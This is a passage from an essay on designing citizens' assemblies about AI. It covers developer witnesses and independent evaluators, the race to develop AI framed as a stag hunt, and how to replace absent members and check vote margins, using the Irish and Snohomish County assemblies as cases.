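Affected groups together are too large a share of the public to exclude, so their members should enter the draw like anyone else. Organisers can use the other arrangements to make up for groups the lottery misses.

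**Witnesses.** A panel mostly needs information from a developer, which a witness can provide without having a vote. But a company can refuse to appear, or agree and then cancel when it dislikes the list of other speakers. If one of five developers cancels, the panel can still hear from the other four, but they cannot describe the fifth company's unreleased models or its safety tests.

Independent evaluators could fill part of the gap. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the kind of access their own employees have. By mid-October, six staff members of the non-profit evaluator METR had this access at Anthropic, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Evaluators could therefore tell an assembly things that the company's own witnesses might leave out.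 But a company that refused to send witnesses could also end the evaluators' access.

Organisers can collect written evidence before the draw, on the understanding that it stays in the record. A company could still decline to answer follow-up questions, but it could no longer withdraw its basic evidence in protest at who was on the panel. A parliament that commissioned the assembly may also be able to use its own powers to demand documents.

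**Advisory and oversight groups** give organised interests some influence over which question the members answer and whom they hear. XR's experience suggests settling several points before anyone joins. In XR Scotland's account, the representatives complained that it was unclear who could decide what, that minutes did not circulate between meetings, and that power stayed with the secretariat. They recommend letting civil society groups choose their own representatives and having two co-chairs, one acceptable to the government and one to civil society.

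The workshop on the question is a good model for choosing evidence. Extinction Rebellion and the government each picked one expert on the climate emergency and one on how ambitious an assembly could be. On an AI assembly, developers and affected groups could each choose some speakers, and an independent chair could choose the rest. If a developer left, its speakers could still appear, and affected groups would gain no extra speaking places.

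The seats should belong to interests rather than organisations, so that if a translators' union leaves, another translators' association can take its place. Developers could share two seats and decide among themselves who fills them, although competitors might struggle to agree. No organisation should have a veto, because it could then stop the process without leaving. The Scottish stewarding group was broad enough to continue after one departure. According to the Scottish Government, it also included young people's representatives and a former energy executive.

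A separate panel for affected groups can include those that are too small for a quota on the main panel. If it had 20 members, four from each of five affected occupations, it would still have three translators after one left, whereas the main panel would probably have had none. The separate panel could hear the same evidence, put questions to the main panel and receive a written reply to each of its proposals. It would have no vote on the final recommendations, so its size would not distort the main panel's balance.

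It is difficult to decide who belongs on a panel of affected people. Organisers could draw lots from the membership lists of unions and professional associations, but freelancers and people in informal work are less likely to be on them. Organisers could combine several lists and add open applications, provided they acknowledge that the panel represents the experience of affected people and is not a sample of any known population. Such a panel also makes it easier for one side of a dispute to walk out together, since its members share a grievance and know each other.

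The Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants everyone affected by a community's decisions about AI to inform those decisions. In September 2026 it held workshops online and in San Francisco and Washington to design a toolkit for community assemblies. Several such assemblies could reach people across borders whom a national panel cannot invite. They would also provide evidence to a national assembly and could continue even if that assembly failed.

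The best evidence on panels that mix lay members with office-holders comes from a 2020 experiment in Turku, Finland, described by Värttö, Jäske and colleagues in *The Development of Democratic Attitudes and Civic Virtues in a Deliberative Mini-Public*. The organisers invited 12,000 residents and randomly assigned 171 participants to 21 online groups, which discussed transport in the city centre. Ten groups contained only citizens, and the other 11 also included city councillors, usually two from different parties.

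Politicians may dominate discussions with citizens, since they are used to arguing in public and know more about the subject. In Turku, citizens' ratings of the discussions did not differ between groups with and without councillors, and 77% of citizens in the mixed groups agreed that the councillors' presence had helped them understand the topic. Support for deliberative democracy rose by almost half a point on a four-point scale in both kinds of group. Belief that the political system responds to citizens rose by 0.12 in the mixed groups and hardly at all in the others, but the two kinds of group did not differ significantly afterwards. Other studies have sometimes found that politicians dominate, so the Turku result shows only that this can be avoided.

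Office-holders would be suitable members of an AI assembly if they were the legislators or regulators who would have to act on its advice. In Turku, each party chose which of its councillors took part, and a party can replace one who drops out. But if a whole party left, the lay members would have good reason to doubt that it would take their recommendations seriously.

The Turku findings do not justify seating developers, who differ from councillors in that councillors answer to voters and have few secrets about transport. Five developers on a panel of 40 would hold 12.5% of the votes. If recommendations needed 80% support, the developers would need only four allies to block one. The withdrawal of a developer with a seat would affect the voting as well as the evidence available to the panel.

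The most robust arrangement is probably to exclude current developer staff from the lottery, take written and oral evidence from their companies, and give both developers and affected groups a minority of seats on an advisory group. A separate panel for affected groups is worth the extra cost when the policy would fall heavily on people a national lottery is unlikely to reach. No assembly has tested the whole combination, but unlike an arrangement that gives organisations seats on the citizens' panel, it lets the panel still meet, vote and report whichever organisation leaves.

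### Which questions depend least on developers

How much an organisation can disrupt an assembly by leaving depends partly on the question the assembly has to answer. A panel needs the developer's logs to work out why a particular model broke into another company's computers, but it needs far less confidential information to decide how much risk the public should accept.

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, separates four tasks that people often group together as AI governance:

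- *Setting out values and acceptable risks* suits an assembly well, because the answer depends on what people want and members have time to think.
- *Diagnosing a technical incident* does not, because it requires speed, specialised knowledge and information that might be dangerous to share.
- *Choosing an emergency response* is also too urgent for an assembly, but members can decide in advance what officials may do in an emergency.
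- *Reviewing an institution's actions afterwards* suits an assembly, because members can judge those actions against rules the public already knows.

This division is sensible, although the tasks overlap. Members need some technical evidence about which warning signs are reliable before they can decide in advance when officials should halt a model's training. Reviewing past decisions also requires records, which the company under review may hold. If a developer refuses to cooperate, a panel would be hurt least when setting values, but a review could stop altogether unless the law requires the company to keep and disclose the records.

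A national assembly on frontier AI could therefore begin by considering which risks are acceptable and how to limit emergency powers. Xiyue cites the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, which turned a long-term emissions target into policy proposals while considering who should bear the burden. An AI assembly could similarly start from a level of risk and ask who should bear the burden of staying below it. Experts could then translate the answer into tests and thresholds.

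### A global assembly on the pace of development

Landemore and Tang want an assembly to help with the harder problem of how competitors can slow down together. Their essay appeared 11 days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI models to improve more slowly. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours, and Elon Musk also expressed support. Landemore and Tang argue that agreement among executives is not enough, because the companies' race is part of a race between the United States and China. American companies and officials use the fear that China will win as their main argument against binding regulation.

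The essay compares both races to a *stag hunt*, a situation in game theory named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but each can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter leaves only for fear that someone else will.

An example with invented numbers shows why trust matters. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each developer, slowing down alone is worth 0, and racing is worth 3 whatever the others do. If a developer has one rival, who will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average, which is better than racing when *p* is above 75%.

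The more developers there are, the surer each must be of the others, because a single departure would end the agreement. If a developer has five rivals and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping to the agreement, the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The developer would then do better to race, even though every company would prefer the slowdown. If each rival's chance rose to 95%, the chance for all five would be about 77%, just enough to make slowing down worthwhile.

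Landemore and Tang conclude that the developers need assurance more than coercion. Assurance consists of a way to verify what each side is doing and a witness whom every side believes. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could provide verification. But the companies engage the evaluators and define the risk thresholds, so the evaluators' reports would not reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. The essay therefore proposes a global citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments.

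The argument depends on the race being a stag hunt. If racing while the rival slowed down were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be better whatever the rival did. The race would then be a *prisoner's dilemma*, which no witness could solve, because each side would want to race even if it were certain that the other would not. Some important people seem to see the race this way. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes President Donald Trump rejecting a slowdown because "whoever wins AI, wins". An assembly might still change that calculation by making racing more politically damaging, but it would be applying pressure, not assuring either side that the other would slow down.

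American members might well disagree with their president. Hendrix reviews five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down, although each poll worded the question differently. A representative group of Americans could therefore support a policy that their government had rejected, and the government would have a motive to dispute how the organisers chose the members.

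A government could also keep its residents from taking part. On a global panel of 100 with seats in proportion to population, about 17 members would come from China and four from the United States. If either government forbade its residents to participate, the panel would lose all of that country's members and their alternates at once. Organisers could fill the seats with people from elsewhere, but the panel would no longer be credible to one of the two governments that matter most. An assembly can make its decisions independently of governments, but it needs their permission to invite people, and its members are still subject to those governments when they go home.

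Landemore's proposal from August depends more on the companies. Its first stage would use their AI models to consult hundreds of millions of people, because no government or broadcaster can reach so many at once. Companies could weaken the consultation by refusing to run it. If the owner of one of the largest chatbots dropped out, the organisers would lose contact with its users, who may differ from other people. Landemore accepts that the users are unrepresentative and that AI models can flatten the world's moral diversity, but would rely on later deliberation between people to correct these faults.

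Under the August plan, the United Nations would convene the final assembly, partly so that technology companies do not end up owning a process they started. No court would enforce the resulting principles. Like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, they would work through reputation, and countries or companies that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or arrangements for sharing chips. These penalties would discourage leaving, but only if the countries that control the research and chips stay in the agreement.

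In an earlier Fortune essay (2023), Landemore, Andrew Sorota and Tang cite a pilot global climate assembly, held online in 2021, and forums that Meta ran with about 6,000 randomly selected users. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, describe a permanent global assembly then being set up, with climate as its first subject. These offer some experience to build on, but none had to persuade rival powers to give up a lead in a technology that both consider vital.

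Other designs would be less vulnerable to one country's refusal. In 2024 Connected by Data, the interim secretariat of Citizens' Track on AI, set out five options: a citizens' review of AI summits and scientific reports, an independent global assembly, dialogues spread around the world, a technology-based consultation, and AI questions added to other deliberations. If dialogues were planned in 50 countries and one refused, the other 49 could still publish their results. But separate dialogues would be worse at producing a single answer about the pace of development, because each group would have heard different evidence and nobody would have had to settle disagreements between countries.

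A more basic objection is that assemblies are the wrong place to look for power over AI. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute criticises research on AI and democracy for focusing on random selection and deliberation, and names Landemore as a leading advocate of combining them. It recommends studying lasting democratic publics and how they shape collective behaviour. One of its co-authors argues more bluntly in Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* that real democracy consists of groups struggling over power and resources, and that at its best it keeps that struggle peaceful and produces some good policies.

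This criticism predates the proposal for an assembly on the pace of AI but also applies to it. A panel that meets for a few weekends and disperses cannot strike, sue or vote a government out, while the companies and governments it advises will remain. Unions, consumer groups and political parties can keep up the pressure, and XR's representatives similarly attributed the success of assemblies to their interaction with popular movements. An assembly on frontier AI would therefore need outside allies that want its recommendations carried out, and the most useful allies would be the organisations with the strongest reasons to leave if they think the process is unfair.

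## Replacing members, voting and reporting after deliberation has begun

The panel loses a vote when a member leaves, but not when an organisation leaves an advisory group. If a member leaves partway through, the organisers can seat an alternate who has followed the sessions, recruit someone new, or leave the seat empty, with or without giving some of the remaining votes more weight.

### How much a newcomer can miss

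An alternate who has attended from the start is the best replacement, because they have heard the same evidence as everyone else. Such an alternate costs about as much as a member. Snohomish County's assembly on AI paid its members $500 each, so three alternates who followed every session would have added $1,500. Organisers must also decide whether these alternates may speak. If they only watch, they will know the evidence but will never have had to defend an opinion. Letting them join the small-group discussions gives them some influence before they have a seat, which seems acceptable as long as they do not vote.

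A new recruit can catch up on part of what they missed. The Irish Citizens' Assembly of 2016–2018 streamed all its public sessions and kept the recordings and papers online, according to its report *The Manner in Which Referenda Are Held & Fixed Term Parliaments* (2018), so someone joining late could watch every speaker. But recordings of speakers don't show what members told each other at their tables, or why they dropped an idea that had looked promising.

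Most assemblies begin with learning, then compare options, and finish by drafting and voting. During the learning stage, a newcomer can watch recordings of the missed sessions and still question later speakers. Someone who arrives during the drafting would be voting on compromises without knowing what each side gave up. The exact cut-off is a matter of judgement, but a reasonable rule is to fill no seats after the learning stage and to give newcomers a vote only once they have watched everything they missed. Under this rule, an assembly on AI that meets over two weekends would admit no new members after the first weekend.

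A member who has heard everything but falls ill on the last day knows enough to vote and only needs a way to do it. Members in Snohomish County voted on their phones, so a remote vote would have needed little new technology. Remote voting works only for recommendations whose wording is final before the member votes.

Leaving the seat empty avoids adding a poorly informed member, but the panel stays unbalanced. If the voting threshold counts only the members present, an absence can also help one side.

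### Late vacancies before the Irish votes on abortion

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly had 99 members and considered five topics in turn, starting with the constitutional restriction on abortion. It recruited 24 replacements before its February 2017 meeting. Nine of them joined after the January meeting, so they had already missed two working weekends.

Four more people withdrew after the February meeting, and the chair, retired judge Mary Laffoy, decided not to replace them. Members had already received and discussed a large amount of complex material on abortion, and only two weekends remained. The assembly therefore expected 95 members at the April meeting, where members voted.

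Leaving the four seats empty was probably the right decision. Four missing votes can change the winner of a yes-or-no question only if the margin is four votes or fewer. Replacements would have voted on one of the most disputed questions in Irish politics after missing more than half of the discussion. The case for empty seats would have been weaker with 20 vacancies, or if all four members had left because they opposed the way the discussion was going. The assembly reported that most members who withdrew over its lifetime did so for personal reasons, such as illness or a change of job, but it did not give separate reasons for these four.

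After the April votes, the assembly began replacing members again. It recruited seven people before the next meeting and 22 more by January 2018. A newcomer who joins between topics has missed none of the evidence on the next one. An assembly on AI that took several questions in turn, such as AI at work and then limits on frontier systems, could also replace members between topics.

### Seven replacements found through a recruiter's contacts

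In the Irish assembly's last large round of replacements, one recruiter broke the selection rules. The assembly needed 13 new members for a weekend on 13 and 14 January 2018, and the search took place over Christmas. RTÉ reported that the assembly had agreed to higher pay for the recruiters because the exercise was late and complex. The recruiters worked for RED C, a market research company, and had to find people by knocking on doors in areas the company assigned. The recruiter who broke the rules instead telephoned people identified through friends and family. Seven people recruited this way attended the weekend and voted on how Ireland should hold referendums.

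The assembly's staff discovered the problem through a random check. The Irish Times reported that they found one new member whom RED C had recruited by telephone, and that an audit by the company then found all seven. Such a check needs few calls, since contacting three of the 13 newcomers at random would have had a 93% chance of reaching at least one of the seven.

Eighty-four people had voted that weekend, including the seven. The assembly concluded that it could no longer determine the majority view on four questions:

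| Question | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Most referendums to hold on one day | Two: 35; three: 34; no limit: 15 | 1 |
| How to count a referendum with more than two options | Ranking the options: 44; most first choices wins: 40 | 4 |
| Early voting in the weeks before a referendum | For: 45; against: 36 | 9 |
| Voting spread over several days | For: 40; against: 41 | 1 |

The Citizens' Assembly treated a result as undeterminable if the margin was less than 14, which is twice seven. On the early voting question, if all seven had voted in favour, removing their votes would leave 38 for and 36 against, and early voting would still win. But if seven properly recruited people had held those seats and all voted against, early voting would have lost by 38 to 43. The stricter test is right when the wrong people have filled seats, because each such seat can move the margin by two votes.

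An empty seat can move the margin by only one vote, but the January meeting had 15 of them. The two effects can be combined. If the wrong people held *s* seats and another *e* seats were empty, a yes-or-no result is safe when its margin is greater than

2*s* + *e*.

In January 2018 this was 14 + 15 = 29, which brings only one more of that weekend's results into doubt. Members supported letting citizens propose constitutional referendums by 53 votes to 24, a margin of exactly 29, so in the worst case that vote would have been a tie. The margins on the remaining questions were all larger than 29.

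No way of counting the votes can undo any influence the seven had on the discussion. They were present while the members settled the ballot paper, and the members accepted changes to it by a show of hands. One change split a question on multi-option referendums into two, producing the second of the four questions in the table.

Laffoy barred the seven from further meetings and published the audit on 21 February 2018. The final report gives the full vote counts and explains which results the assembly withdrew. RED C suspended the recruiter. The assembly did not repeat the meeting, according to The Journal's *Seven people who took part in the last Citizens' Assembly*.

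The assembly corrected the record quickly and openly. But RED C had investigated its own work, and a spokeswoman for the Pro Life Campaign called for an independent audit. Another anti-abortion group, Save the 8th, called the assembly an "unrepresentative sham", although the seven had joined months after the votes on abortion. An assembly on AI should expect opponents of its main recommendation to use any recruitment failure against it, even one that could not have affected that recommendation.

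The audit also revealed that RED C had repeatedly asked the assembly to pay its members, so that recruiters could attract people who were not already interested in political debate. Laffoy refused and still defended the decision after the audit. Payment would not have stopped a recruiter from breaking the rules, but it might have made it easier to find 13 people at Christmas.

### Forty seats and 29 voters in Snohomish County

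Snohomish County, north of Seattle, has more than 870,000 residents. Its assembly on AI met over three weekends in May and June 2026, and accounts differ on how many members it had. The National Civic League, whose subsidiary Civic Genius ran the assembly, announced in *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* that 40 residents had begun work on the weekend of 2 May. New America's notice for a discussion on 2 November also described 40 residents deliberating over three weekends. But Sanford (2026), in *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies*, and KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* both give 29.

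Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* reports that the organisers put together a group of 40, of whom 32 came on the first day and 29 took part in the final recommendations. Eight people therefore never appeared and three left later, a total loss of 27.5%.

The figure of 32 comes from this one article, written in partnership with Civic Marketplace, a company whose chief executive spoke at the assembly. The company has no obvious reason to understate attendance. However, the article quotes Jillian Youngblood, director of Civic Genius, describing "five tables of eight" at the second weekend, which would seat 40. She may have been describing the planned layout.

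No published account covers why the 11 people were missing or whether the organisers had alternates. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* announced that another non-profit, FIDE North America, would evaluate the process. An evaluation could still answer both questions, but none has appeared.

Alternates would probably have helped, because eight of the 11 seats were empty on the first day, when a replacement would have missed nothing. The organisers already offered pay and childcare, so such support does not always prevent withdrawals.

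There is no sign that critics of AI left as a group. Jessica Rhodes, a member who described herself to KNKX as "very against AI", complained that the facilitators dismissed concerns about its environmental impact. She stayed, and she and a few others wrote their own environmental recommendations, which the organisers agreed to include as an appendix. Adding such an appendix takes little effort and gives unhappy members a reason to stay.

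### What the empty seats could have changed

The members approved 35 of more than 50 recommendations, each of which needed at least 80% support. KNKX reported that one recommendation failed with 79%. It would have had the county use AI to help its staff but not to replace a whole department or type of job.

If all 29 members voted, 79% means 23 votes in favour. Eighty percent of 29 is 23.2, so the recommendation needed 24 and fell one vote short. If one member did not vote, 22 out of 28 would also round to 79% and fall one vote short.

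If the 11 missing people had voted, support for the recommendation could have been anywhere from 57.5% (23 of 40), if all 11 had opposed it, to 85% (34 of 40), if all 11 had supported it.

Anyone can run this check on any assembly's results. If a panel has *N* seats, *v* people vote and *f* of them are in favour, support on the full panel would have been between

*f*/*N* and (*f* + *N* − *v*)/*N*.

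If the whole range is on one side of the threshold, votes from the empty seats could not have changed whether the recommendation passed. If the range spans the threshold, those votes could have changed the outcome.

With an 80% threshold, very few results pass this test. The recommendation needed 32 votes on a full panel of 40, and only 29 people voted. Even the one recommendation that every voter supported could have failed if all 11 missing people had opposed it. That is hard to believe, so the more useful number is how many of the 11 would have had to agree:

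| Votes in favour out of 29 | Support among voters | Range with 40 voters | Missing people needed to reach 32 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 79% | 57.5–85% | 9 of 11 |
| 24 | 83% | 60–87.5% | 8 of 11 |
| 28 | 97% | 70–97.5% | 4 of 11 |
| 29 | 100% | 72.5–100% | 3 of 11 |

Barrett and Greene report that one recommendation had unanimous support and seven others had more than 95%, which means 28 votes if everyone voted. Those eight would probably still have passed if the 11 missing people had voted. A recommendation that just passed with 24 votes would have needed votes from eight of the 11, and could easily have failed if they were somewhat more sceptical than the rest.

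The failed recommendation might have passed if the full panel had voted. If each of the 11 missing members had been as likely to support it as those who voted, there would have been about a 59% chance of at least nine more votes in favor, enough for it to pass.

The organisers reduced the damage by including recommendations with between 50% and 80% of the vote in the final report, labelled as having "broad support". That label is safe for the recommendation on replacing staff, because its 23 votes are a majority of the full panel of 40, whatever the absent members thought. It is less safe for recommendations with fewer votes, since one with 15 votes had a majority of the 29 voters but could have had the support of only 37.5% of the full panel.

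The choice of *N* determines which losses the check covers. If *N* is the 32 people who came on the first day, the check leaves out the eight who never appeared. The failed recommendation would then have had between 72% and 81% support, and would have passed only if all three people who left later had supported it.

An organiser who wants to flag doubtful results needs an assumption between the worst case and missing people being just like those who stayed. They could flag any result that would change if the missing people had been 20 percentage points more or less favourable than the voters. In Snohomish County, this would flag only recommendations with 22, 23 or 24 votes. The 20-point figure is arbitrary, so the organisers should choose it before the vote.

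These calculations add only the missing people's own votes. If they had attended, they would also have spoken, and one persuasive person could have changed several other votes.

### Reweighting the votes of those who stay

Survey companies often correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to people from under-represented groups. An assembly could do the same by multiplying each member's vote by the number of seats their group should have and dividing by the number it still has.

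The hypothetical panel should have 24 members without a degree and 16 with one. Suppose six members without a degree and two graduates leave, so 18 and 14 remain. Each vote from a member without a degree would count as 24/18, or about 1.33, and each graduate's vote as 16/14, or about 1.14. If six of the 18 members without a degree and 12 of the 14 graduates support a motion, its support is 56% without weights (18 of 32) and 54% with them. The groups disagree sharply, but weighting changes the result by only two points because the panel is still fairly close to its quotas.

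Larger corrections are possible only when a group has lost most of its members, and then a few people carry too much weight. If a group should have four seats on a panel of 40 and three of its members leave, the remaining member's vote counts four times and makes up 10% of the total. A standard formula from survey statistics divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares to give the number of equally weighted votes that would be as precise. With 36 votes of weight 1 and one of weight 4, that is 1,600/52, or about 31, even though 37 people voted. If the fourth member also leaves, weighting cannot restore the group's share of the vote.

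Weighting votes by age and education leaves the balance of opinion skewed if people with one view are more likely to withdraw. Choosing replacements matched on those traits has the same problem. Weighting by an opinion recorded at registration would help more, but it would make some people's votes count extra because of an answer nobody could check.

Even in a secret vote, each ballot must carry a code for the voter's group so that someone can apply the weights. When only one person remains in a group, the code identifies them. The Irish members voted in booths and the Snohomish members voted anonymously, so both assemblies would have had to give up some secrecy to weight their votes.

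Small weighting adjustments can also reverse a close result, so whoever chooses the traits used for weighting could decide the outcome. On the recommendation about replacing staff, six of 29 voters were not in favour. If weighting lowered those six votes from 1 to an average of 0.96 each, with the total still 29, support would rise to just above 80%.

Each member should therefore have one vote. A weighted result is still worth publishing beside the actual one if the organisers chose the traits in advance and each group is large enough to keep individual votes secret. If both give the same outcome, the imbalance on those traits made no difference. If they differ, the organisers should group the result with the other doubtful ones.

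### Language models in the empty chair

A language model can suggest what people outside the room might object to, but it cannot replace a missing member. Fulay and Roy (2025, *The Empty Chair*) tested this use at a three-day student assembly on how an American university should reduce its carbon emissions. The 19 delegates were undergraduates who had volunteered rather than being chosen by lottery, and most already cared about the environment. Staff and local residents were missing from the start.

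For one hour, the delegates worked in four groups to draft questions for a panel of experts. During the first half hour, the software only transcribed their conversation. It then used the transcript to generate three fictional people with a stake in the subject whose views had not come up, such as a local shop owner or a worker who maintains university buildings. Each had an age, an income, a political leaning and a life story, and at least one had little interest in sustainability. The delegates chose one character, read its objections and discussed whether to act on them. The software could also write a question from the character's point of view.

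The delegates found this useful. They rated the tool's ability to start discussion of missing perspectives 6.2 on average, on what appears to be a seven-point scale. The questions it wrote scored 5.4, the lowest reported score, and some delegates thought them too general. Most of those questions did not make the final list, but two groups proposed questions about costs for small businesses that closely resembled the tool's suggestions.

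Delegates' self-reported empathy for people who disagreed with them also rose by about 0.7 of a point from before the assembly. Fulay and Roy do not credit the tool with the change, because delegates spent the rest of the day in other discussions and there was no comparison group. The researchers also did not ask any real shop owners or maintenance workers whether the characters resembled them. This is a serious gap, because earlier research has found that language models are less accurate about minorities and can caricature them. One delegate warned that the tool could stifle diverse voices by serving as a poor substitute for real people.

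The trial used GPT-4o, which is now well behind the best models, so the complaint about general questions may be out of date. A better model still couldn't reveal what a particular absent person thinks.

Letting a model prompt discussion is much safer than letting it vote. Members can ignore an unhelpful suggestion, as the students ignored most of the software's questions, but not a vote. If a model had filled the 11 empty seats in Snohomish County, its votes could have decided whether the recommendation on replacing staff passed. The 11 simulated members would also have come from one system, so a single bias in its training or a change in its instructions could have shifted all their votes. On a panel about AI policy, the company that made the model could have an interest in the result.

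If organisers use such a tool, they should label its output as suggestions from software and keep it out of drafting recommendations and counting votes. They should first try to consult the members who withdrew, whom they can usually contact. Someone who cannot return for a weekend may still be willing to answer a few questions by telephone or comment on a draft. Volunteers from the same group who were not selected can do so too, and unlike an invented character, they can object when others misunderstand them.

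### What to publish

The basic record is the number of people at each stage. The accounts of the Snohomish County assembly supply most of it, though a reader has to combine several of them:

| Stage | People in Snohomish County |
|---|---|
| Invitation | 15,000 letters by post and about 250 delivered by hand |
| Pool of volunteers | Not given |
| Draw | 40 |
| First day | 32 |
| Final vote | 29 |

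The organisers should also show how many people were in each quota group at each stage from the pool onwards, beside that group's share of the population. They usually know only what the address list contains about the people invited. If they asked volunteers about their views on AI, they should include those answers in the table as well. They can combine very small groups to protect individuals' privacy.

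Three other things belong in the record:

- **Withdrawals and stated reasons.** The Irish assembly published how many members it replaced after each meeting, and how many of them had never attended. An assembly on AI should do the same and add the number of people who gave each broad type of reason, including objections to the process. It should also give the number of seats left empty.
- **The replacement rules, with the date the organisers adopted them.** The rules should cover where replacements come from, who chooses among them, the last day anyone can join, and what a newcomer must watch or read before voting. They should also state whether a threshold counts the people present or all the seats. The organisers need to publish all this before the draw, when nobody knows which side a vacancy will help.
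- **Every result as a count of votes.** Percentages alone make errors hard to spot. In February 2018 the Citizens' Assembly announced that members had favoured spreading referendum voting over several days, with 51%. The table of votes in its final report shows that they had rejected the idea by 41 to 40.

Beside each count, the organisers can state how many seats were empty and whether the missing votes could have changed the outcome. For the recommendation on replacing county staff, they could report that 23 of 29 voters were in favour, that 11 seats were empty, and that 80% of the full panel would have approved it if nine of the 11 missing votes had been in favour.
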